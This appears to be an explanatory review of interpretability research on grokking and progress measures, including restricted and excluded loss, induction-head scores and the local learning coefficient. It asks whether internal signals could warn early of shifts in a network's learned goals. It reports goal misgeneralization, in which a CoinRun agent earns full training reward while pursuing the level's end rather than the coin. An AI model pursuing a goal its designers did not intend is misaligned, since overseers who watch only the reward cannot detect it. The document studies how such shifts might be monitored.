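# Internal progress measures as early warnings of changes in generalization and learned goals

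## Grokking, progress measures and learned goals: the basic ideas

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers usually follow training by its results, such as how many questions the network answers correctly or how much reward an agent collects. A progress measure is a number, computed repeatedly during training, that tracks the formation of a mechanism inside the network more smoothly and earlier than those results do. In small networks trained on arithmetic, the mechanism for solving unseen problems can take shape thousands of training steps before the network starts to solve them. In video games, an agent can collect full reward throughout training while pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. Progress measures can give early warning of the arithmetic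 ability, but it is an open question whether similar measures could also give early warning of a change in an agent's goal.

### Training, testing and checkpoints

Researchers normally split their examples into a training set and a test set (some papers call it the validation set). They use only the training set to adjust the network's weights, and they use the test set to measure how the network does on examples it wasn't trained on. Accuracy is the share of answers the network gets right. Loss is the quantity that training reduces. When the network picks from a fixed list of answers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over examples.

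Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 30%, but still assigns 40% to a wrong one. The loss on that question falls from about 4.6 to 1.2, but accuracy is unchanged because the network gets the question wrong both times.

At each training step, the algorithm makes a small change to the weights, chosen to lower the loss on a batch of training examples. Many set-ups add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In its simplest form the update is w ← (1 − λ)w − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient (slope) of the loss, η sets the size of the step and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight stays large only if the gradient updates keep counteracting the decay, so weight decay favours smaller weights among solutions that fit the training data equally well. A checkpoint is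 a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Researchers can compute any measure of the network at each checkpoint and plot how it changes over training.

An ordinary test set contains the same kinds of examples as the training set, while an off-distribution input is of a kind absent from training. The difference matters because several rules can fit the same training data but give different answers on other inputs. The rule a network applies to new inputs is its generalization strategy. When all the candidate rules fit the training data, training accuracy cannot be used to determine which one the network applies.

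### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so it had to learn any structure from how the symbols combined.

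The resulting training curve has become the standard picture of the phenomenon. Within the first thousand steps, accuracy on the training equations comes close to 100%. Accuracy on the held-out equations stays near chance, about one in 97, and barely improves until roughly step 100,000. It then climbs, coming close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorized half a table and learned nothing about division. The test loss was no better a guide at that point. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, meaning the network put less and less probability on the correct answers, and it fell only afterwards.

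Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking. The fast climb after the long plateau is a transition, a short period of training in which a measured quantity changes quickly, with nearly flat periods before and after.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. When the network trained on about 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, removing one more percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the gap between the training and test curves mostly closed. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its training data but never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. This case deserves as much attention for early warning as the famous grokking curve, because training accuracy alone would not distinguish a run that is about to grok from one that will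 go on memorizing.

The role of weight decay is less settled. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried, but they produced their division curve without it to show how late generalization can begin. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113 and found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure towards simpler solutions). One explanation they cite for grokking without weight decay is that an anomaly in the optimizer can act as regularization.

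The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. However, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions of grokking experiments apply to the training of large language models, which differs in data, weight decay and the number of passes over each example.

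Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines grokking by the step at which training accuracy becomes nearly perfect and the much later step at which test accuracy does. "Nearly perfect" needs a cut-off, and moving it from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay between the two steps. Zhao therefore recommends also reporting continuous quantities, such as the loss or the size of the weights.

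### What a progress measure has to do

The idea that a flat curve can hide steady progress predates the analysis of grokked networks. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied this using a task called sparse parity. The network sees a string of, for example, 50 bits and must report whether the number of ones among three particular bits is even or odd, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess that includes two of the three right bits is no better correlated with the answer than any other wrong guess. So accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then rises sharply.

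According to the mathematical analysis by Barak and colleagues, training gradually amplifies the right weights while the error stays the same. This happens because the slope of the loss is already slightly different at the start of training for the relevant bits than for the irrelevant ones. They also found evidence that the network does not search at random until it gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and in a million trials none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and hardly on the order of the examples. A simple measure of this gradual change is the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grows during the plateau and behaves differently when the network trains on pure noise.

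Barak and colleagues defined progress measures as quantities that depend on the current state of training, such as the weights, and predict how much longer the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues restated the idea as three conditions. A progress measure must precede the change in behaviour, be causally linked to it, and vary more smoothly than the behaviour does.

A progress measure can give early warning only if it changes before test accuracy does. One that changes at the same time may help explain what happened, but it leaves no time to act.

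Requiring a causal link excludes numbers that change before the transition only by coincidence. The count of training steps, for example, rises smoothly before every transition, but it would also have risen in the run that memorized x³ + xy² + y and never generalized. To establish a causal link, researchers remove the part of the network that the measure tracks and check whether the behaviour disappears, as Nanda and colleagues did after working out how their networks add.

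Smoothness matters because a quantity that stays flat and then jumps has no intermediate values to show how far along the process is, although it could still serve as an alarm if it jumped early. A quantity that changes gradually can be compared from one checkpoint to the next, and perhaps extrapolated.

All three conditions can hold without anyone being able to predict when the change will come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general account of the level of their measures at which new behaviour would appear. Barak and colleagues' original wording is stricter because it includes predicting the time to success.

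Another limitation is that most known measures are retrospective. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually analyse the finished network, derive a measure from the mechanism they find, and then compute it on checkpoints saved during training. Only a prospective measure, which researchers fix before they know the outcome, could provide a warning during a run.

### What an agent has learned to pursue

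In grokking, the hidden change eventually shows up in the test score, but an agent's goal can change without affecting any score its trainers monitor.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In every training level the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

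Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities on off-distribution inputs but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish the intended objective, here the coin, from the behavioural objective, the reward the agent appears to be maximizing. In this sense, a learned goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour is organized to bring about, as shown by what it pursues when the candidate goals require different actions. This definition does not imply that the system has desires or awareness.

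Even in this small game, the learned goal takes some care to identify. "Move right" and "go to the wall" fit the agent's behaviour equally well as long as the wall is solid. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop there. A real internal signal can therefore mislead if it comes from the wrong part of the system.

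Scores on the altered levels can also mislead, because an agent heading right often touches the coin by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way touched the coin in 59.13% of levels with a displaced coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than a partly learned goal of reaching coins.

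The problem was easy to fix once it was known. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the result by randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Two checkpoints from the original training, where the coin is always at the end, could have different goals, with one heading for the coin and the other for the right-hand edge. They could still take the same path and collect the same reward on every training level, in which case their training behaviour would not tell them apart. In CoinRun, moving the coin is a better behavioural test. But designing such a test requires already suspecting which two goals to separate and being able to build a situation in which they conflict. An internal signal would be useful when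 either condition is not met. Langosco and colleagues tested agents that had finished training, so their results show which goal the agent ended up with, but not when it acquired that goal.

### Lead time and false alarms

A signal's lead time is the number of training steps between a change in the signal and the change in behaviour it is meant to predict. In the modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues, for instance, the generalizing circuit (the part of the network that computes the rule rather than storing training examples) began to form about 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped. Both ends of this interval depend on a choice of threshold, as Zhao's remark about cut-offs implies. The later end is even harder to determine for a learned goal, because the change in behaviour shows up only on inputs where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, and the lead time cannot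 be measured without such inputs.

A false alarm occurs when the signal changes but the behaviour does not change afterwards. A miss occurs when the behaviour changes without warning from the signal. A more sensitive threshold generally gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Barez and colleagues describe work on forecasting whether a language model will memorize a given text. In that case, a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute, so it makes sense to tolerate many false alarms. A signal that halted an expensive training run each time it fired would have to be much more reliable.

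A study that includes only runs that grokked can report a lead time, but estimating a false-alarm rate also requires runs that never generalized. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before behavioural ones are retrospective.

### Four views on what to measure

Researchers disagree about where to look for such a signal. One group starts from a known mechanism. They identify the circuit that performs the task in the trained network, then compute how much of it is present at each earlier checkpoint. This makes the causal link as strong as it can be, but the analysis takes much manual effort and the resulting measure applies to only one task.

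Other researchers study the geometry of the loss, meaning how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss shrinks. A lower LLC indicates a simpler solution.

Researchers can compute general statistics of weights and activations (the intermediate values a network computes for an input) without knowing the final mechanism. Barak and colleagues' largest weight change is one such statistic. It is still unclear whether researchers can use statistics this general to distinguish the change they care about from everything else that happens in training.

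The remaining view is that finer measurement of behaviour may make internal signals unnecessary, since the probability of the right answer can rise gradually even when accuracy jumps. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations.

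## The case for measuring a mechanism that has been reverse-engineered

When a network's test accuracy jumps, some part of the network is producing the new answers, and that part took time to develop during training. Nanda and colleagues propose tracking its development directly, by working out the algorithm the trained network uses and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. The resulting number has a known meaning because it tracks the growth of the part of the network that gives right answers. If a statistic merely tends to move before a transition, and we don't know why, it is hard to know when it will stop predicting transitions.

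### Sparse parity and the Fourier gap

In the sparse-parity task of Barak and colleagues, a network must discover which few bits of a long string determine the answer. This task is a good place to start because we can predict mathematically which weights should grow.

If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Any function of the whole string is a weighted sum of parities. The weight on each set's parity is called a Fourier coefficient, and it equals the average, over all strings, of the function times that parity.

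Suppose a single neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the relevant bits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a simple loss that rewards agreement between the neuron's output and the correct answer, the gradient for each weight is, up to sign, the average product of the correct answer and that weight's bit, counting only the strings on which the neuron is active. For bit 1, this product is the parity of bits 2, 3 and 4, because bit 1 times itself is always 1. For an irrelevant bit, such as bit 9, it is the parity of bits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient over three bits for a relevant weight and over five for an irrelevant one. The three-bit coefficient is larger for this neuron, so the relevant weights get a slightly stronger push from the first step.

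Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. With k relevant bits among n, the two coefficients cover k − 1 and k + 1 bits, and the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as the string gets longer. Noise hides a gap that small in any single gradient. Over t steps, however, the consistent push on the relevant weights grows roughly in proportion to t, while random errors grow only in proportion to √t, so the relevant weights eventually outgrow the others. In the runs that Barak and colleagues plotted, the loss improved visibly only after the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

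The gap can serve as a progress measure. On small problems, Barak and colleagues computed it exactly by averaging over every possible string, and found that it grew during training in a network of one neuron with a sine-wave response. Their theory had predicted that the gap would exist but not that it would grow. For a simplified architecture, they also proved that the plateau takes up nearly all the training time when n is large and there are at least three relevant bits. However, very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to a power improved steadily from the start when trained on large batches, so the ordinary error curve already showed their progress.

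To compute the Fourier gap, a researcher has to know which bits are relevant. That is easy in an experiment where the researcher chose them, but not in a training run whose solution nobody knows yet, because the relevant bits are what the network still has to learn.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues had no comparable theory of how a network learns modular addition, so they reverse-engineered a trained network. Their main network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers, a and b, and had to give their sum modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). They set the weight decay to 1 and trained for 40,000 epochs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

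Their analysis showed that the network places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. It does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next means turning through an angle of w = 2πk/113, so a number a sits at the angle wa. Going up by 113 makes k complete turns and leads back to the same place, which is why the wrap-around in modular addition takes no extra work. The computation has four steps:

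1. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input symbol into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and neuron layers multiply these values to get the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is the cosine of the angle between the sum and c, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
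4. The network adds up these cosines over its circles, giving each circle some weight. The total is the score, or logit, of answer c, and the network gives higher probability to answers with higher scores.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller case, such as addition modulo 7 with a = 3 and b = 5, where the correct answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, the angle for a number is 2π/7 times the number. The embedding gives cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434 for 3, and cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975 for 5. Combining them with the identities gives cosine 0.623 and sine 0.782, the position of 1 on the circle. With equal weight on each circle, the scores for the seven possible answers are as follows.

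| Answer c | Frequency 1 alone | Frequencies 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | 0.401 |
| **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 2 | 0.623 | 0.401 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −1.123 |
| 4 | −0.901 | −0.277 |
| 5 | −0.901 | −0.277 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −1.123 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours come close. Adding a second frequency raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the runners-up to 0.401, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The margin grows from 0.377 to 1.599.

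With 113 numbers, a single circle separates the right answer from wrong ones much less clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies.

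### Evidence from removing parts

Several observations of the intact network suggested this algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's response to the inputs. A sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. But a pattern can be present in a network without producing the answers, so the stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means deleting or replacing a component and measuring the loss again.

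The finished network's test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the output scores except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one key frequency increased the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. By their account, the connection between the neurons and the output scores should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

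The loss fell when everything outside the circuit was deleted, so those parts no longer helped on unseen pairs and slightly hurt performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same result. Removing the key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered them.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The two progress measures of Nanda and colleagues are these same deletions, repeated at every checkpoint. Both start from the network's output scores for all 113 × 113 pairs. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the scores as a sum of waves in a and b, which one can sort into three parts:

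scores = constant + key + rest

The key part contains 20 terms, four for each of the five key frequencies. These four are the products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b that the trigonometric identities require. The rest contains all the other waves.

**Restricted loss** is the loss the network would have if its scores were only *constant + key*. It is low when the generalizing circuit can solve the task by itself.

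**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the scores include only *constant + rest*. Memorized answers are spread over the whole range of frequencies, so deleting five frequencies leaves them mostly intact, and excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorization. It rises when the network comes to depend on the circuit even for examples it has already memorized.

The researchers get each value by intervening on the network, so they don't need a separate argument for the causal link. The two measures also measure different things, since the circuit could be good enough to solve the task while the network still relied mainly on memorization.

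### The three phases

Plotted over the main network's training, the measures divide it into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | falls suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

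The middle row is the main evidence for this approach. For 8,000 epochs the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, so someone watching them would have had no reason to expect a change. During that time the excluded loss rose as the network shifted from recalling the training answers to computing them. The restricted loss also began to fall at some point in this period.

The network could contain a working circuit and still fail the test because the memorized answers still contributed to its scores, and on an unseen pair those contributions were noise. Nanda and colleagues checked this by keeping only the key frequencies at earlier checkpoints, which improved accuracy during training. The network had therefore learned to generalize before test loss fell, which happened only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the memorized part.

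Weight decay probably drives the circuit's formation too. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup, as expected if the circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorization requires. Other researchers have used this difference in efficiency to predict which solution a run will reach. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay, which never grokked and whose excluded loss never rose.

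That run is a useful check because the excluded loss stayed flat in a network that did not generalize, but it is only one run. The networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs also failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs, and Nanda and colleagues plotted only the training and test losses for those. Anyone who wants to use excluded loss as an alarm would need to know whether it stayed flat in those networks too, or rose part of the way and stopped.

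The same three phases appeared in the four additional networks. In all five, memorization was complete by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks. So the end of memorization, the only phase boundary visible in the ordinary training loss, does not indicate when a network will generalize.

### Combining permutations

A measure that worked on one arithmetic task might have worked only because of peculiarities of that task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested this by training networks on group composition. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in which doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Given rearrangements a and b, the network has to output the one rearrangement equivalent to carrying out both.

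Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. If c is right, the result is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations in the plane. The diagonal sum is then 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the cosine in the earlier network.

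In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, while the standard representation assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to every rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues adapted restricted and excluded loss to these two representations and again found memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, although the phases partly overlapped. Test performance improved during cleanup, after the restricted loss had started to fall.

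So the method carried over to a harder task, but the network learned parts of the mechanism at very different times, which complicates early warning. It learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. Knowing whether the answer is even or odd still leaves 60 possibilities, so the sign representation cannot solve the task alone. Deleting it from the finished network raised the loss only from 0.000002 to 0.0009, whereas deleting the standard representation raised it to 7.55. Someone tracking only the sign representation would have seen part of the final algorithm appear nearly 50,000 epochs before the part that performance mostly depended on. In a different run, test performance improved in two stages because the network learned its representations at different times.

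Chughtai and colleagues found that 50 networks trained on the same task from different starting weights differed in which representations they learned and how many. Every network they analysed, on seven groups and in two architectures, used some version of the general algorithm. They concluded that interpreting one network can reveal the family of possible mechanisms but not which one the next network will use.

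### Induction heads in language models

Language models are too large for anyone to have analysed one as completely as the addition network, but researchers understand some of their parts. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats the word "Ada". The circuit uses two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head stores at each position a record of the previous word, so the position of "Lovelace" carries the record "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the other head, called the induction head, locates the position with that record and makes the word there, "Lovelace", a likely next word.

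This description suggests a score, which is how much of a head's attention goes to the word that came after the earlier occurrence. Researchers can compute it for every head at every checkpoint. Unlike the key frequencies, it doesn't require knowing in advance which head will carry out the mechanism. According to Nanda and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and colleagues used their understanding of small models this way in 2022 to study how medium-sized language models acquire in-context learning, the ability to use information given earlier in the same text. The mechanism is partial, and a rising score would give no warning about abilities that depend on other circuits.

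It is also unclear how much lead time such a score could provide. Nanda and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to continue repeated passages in sequences of random symbols. When it saw new sequences at every step, its training and test losses dropped sharply together as the induction heads formed. The two losses separated, and the network grokked, only when they restricted it to 512 examples. In the addition network, much of the lead time was the time it took to remove memorized answers that interfered with a working circuit. A language model that sees most of its training text only once has less memorization to remove, so its behaviour may change soon after a circuit is complete.

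Sparse parity shows that progress can be hidden even without memorization. In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues gave their networks new examples at every step, and the relevant weights made hidden progress by growing while still too small to affect the answers. Nanda and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with induction circuits. Each of the two heads is useless without the other on random sequences, yet training builds both. They speculate that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of both heads, which make each other slightly useful. As each head improves, the pressure to improve the other increases, so progress starts slowly and accelerates. If they are right, an internal score could pick up a signal before the transition, but the signal would be weak early on.

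### Measuring before the outcome is known

The most serious objection to restricted and excluded loss is that they are retrospective, because Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by analysing the connection between neurons and outputs in the finished network. At epoch 5,000 of the original run, nobody could have calculated either measure, because nobody knew which five of the 56 frequencies were key. Knowing the frequencies from one network would not have helped with the next, because the four additional networks each settled on a different set of three or four. The 8,000-epoch gap between the two events in the network is therefore real, but it gave nobody advance warning.

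Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that partly meets this objection. It involves deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn, rather than the key ones together, computing the excluded loss each time and taking the highest value. They report that the resulting curves looked broadly similar, though they did not print them. This variant doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, so a researcher could choose it before starting a new run. But someone must first have discovered, from at least one finished network, that the solution to modular addition consists of frequencies. The measure can therefore be applied during training only to networks that learn a task after the first one has been studied. That would be useful to a developer who trains many similar models and wants to know when a familiar ability will appear, but it would be of little help with an ability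 nobody has seen before.

They also tracked the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, and applied it to the strengths of the frequencies in the network's weights. It is near 0 when all the frequencies are about equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. Computing it requires only the Fourier basis (the list of possible waves), not the key frequencies, which would make it convenient as an alarm. In the main network, however, it rose sharply during cleanup, at the same time as the test loss fell. In the four additional networks, it rose slowly during the first two phases and quickly only in cleanup. The slow early increase might contain some information, but the rapid rise came too late to be a warning.

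The Gini coefficient can also miss generalization altogether. Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Those with half their neurons switched off at a time reached over 99.95% test accuracy, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with about 0.7 to 0.8 for similar networks trained with weight decay. A warning threshold based on the weight-decay networks would never have triggered for these dropout networks.

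In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call Fourier-based measures "often overly complex and impractical" and propose a much simpler one, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, such as 5 and 6. They report that its curve is nearly identical to the test loss curve, so it provides no lead time. Its connection to the algorithm is also uncertain. In the main addition network, four of the five key frequencies place consecutive numbers more than 110 degrees apart on their circles, so the algorithm does not require neighbours to be close. In a network like that, the average distance could fall simply because weight decay was shrinking the whole embedding.

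Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that, even knowing the right frequencies, no one could have used these curves to predict when the transition would happen. The restricted loss starts to fall well before the test loss does, but its curve bends only when grokking begins. A rising excluded loss would have justified saying that a generalizing circuit was forming, but it would not have shown whether this would take another thousand epochs or another ten thousand.

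The retrospective problem is worse for learned goals. Researchers might take apart the finished CoinRun agent and find the mechanism that sends it to the right-hand end of the level, and could then trace how that mechanism grew during training. But to catch a change as it happened, they would need to recognize the mechanism of a goal the agent had not yet acquired and that they might not have thought of.

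### Ways to extend the method to larger models

Nanda and colleagues describe three ways the approach might help with models much larger than their own, depending on how far interpretability research advances.

In the most ambitious case, researchers would come to understand the mechanisms behind much of what a large model does. They could then use the parts of each mechanism as progress measures, as researchers have done for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues were unsure whether interpretability would ever reach that point, or whether all of a large model's sophisticated behaviour has an explanation people could understand. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

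They found it relatively plausible that researchers will understand small models thoroughly and large ones only in fragments. Researchers could then use what they learn from the small models to decide what to measure in the large ones, as they did with induction heads. This works to the extent that large models reuse the mechanisms of small ones. Chughtai and colleagues found variation even between networks trained on the same task, which is a reason for caution. A good measure would have to cover the whole family of mechanisms that a model might use, as the highest excluded loss covers all 56 frequencies.

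If people cannot understand the mechanisms of large models, automated tools might still produce descriptions of those mechanisms that work as progress measures, even if no one could read them. Researchers could also look for measures that do not depend on the task and test them on small networks whose mechanisms are known. The addition network suits such tests because its circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 while its test loss stayed flat. A measure that changes only after epoch 9,400 fails because it does not detect the circuit as it forms.

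## The case for measuring the geometry of the loss: the local learning coefficient

A researcher can compute restricted or excluded loss only after working out how the network solves its task. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues, several of them at the research organization Timaeus, use a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. In their view, a network develops in stages, and each major reorganization changes the geometry of the loss around the current weights. Researchers could monitor this geometry during training and, when it changes, look inside the network to find out what was reorganized. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents this approach as an alternative to the task-specific measures of Barak and Nanda.

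The local learning coefficient measures degeneracy. A loss is degenerate at a point if the weights can change in some directions without affecting it. For example, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value. Simpler solutions leave the weights more freedom to change without affecting the loss.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a network's weights are at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most a small amount ε. These settings fill a region of some volume V(ε). The region gets smaller as ε does, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast:

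V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

Here c is a constant. In some cases the formula has an extra factor involving log ε, which changes much more slowly.

Two networks with a single weight w make this concrete.

- If the loss is w², it stays within ε while w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The region has width 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, w can range from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). The region has width 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

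Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10. The second loss has a flatter bottom, so more settings of w are nearly as good as the best one. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error.

When several weights contribute to the loss separately, their exponents add up. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If all d weights behave like w², the LLC is d/2. The exponents don't add when weights multiply each other, as weights in successive layers do. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of only 1/4, since either weight can vary freely while the other is zero.

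Steepness does not affect the LLC. The loss 100w² rises much faster than w², but both have an LLC of 1/2, because steepness changes only the constant c. This is the main difference from older measures of flatness, which use the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. At its minimum, w⁴ has a second derivative of zero, as does the loss for a weight that does nothing, so the Hessian is the same for both. Steepness can also differ between sets of weights that give the same answers. In a network whose neurons output zero for negative sums, multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves every answer unchanged but alters the curvature of the loss. Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates do not affect the LLC.

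### The critical sample size

The theoretical reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models with degenerate losses. A Bayesian learner gives every set of weights a probability that depends on how well those weights explain the data. A region of weights can therefore have a high total probability because its best weights explain the data very well or because it contains a large volume of weights that explain it fairly well.

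The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions, so the most probable region has the lowest free energy. With n training examples, it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example at the region's minimum and the logarithm is natural.

Now compare a simple solution A with a more accurate but more complicated solution B, which has a lower loss and a higher LLC. They are equally probable when

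nL_A + λ_A log n = nL_B + λ_B log n

Moving the losses to one side and the LLCs to the other gives the critical sample size n*:

n* / log n* = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

If the LLCs differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. With 5,000 examples, B's greater accuracy lowers its free energy by 50 relative to A, but its complexity raises it by 85, so A has the lower free energy. With 20,000 examples, the two effects are 200 and 99, so B has the lower free energy. The switch from A to B is abrupt. If we ignore the smaller terms that the formula omits, the odds are roughly 85 to 1 in favour of A at 500 examples below n*, and about the same in favour of B at 500 above it.

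This sudden switch resembles a transition in training, but n is the number of training examples, not training steps, and it stays fixed while a network groks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore separate which solution is statistically preferred from when training moves to it. If a memorizing and a generalizing solution both fit the training data almost perfectly, their losses are nearly equal, and under the formula the one with the lower LLC is preferred. That may explain which solution the network ends up at, but not why it first spends thousands of steps at the memorizing one.

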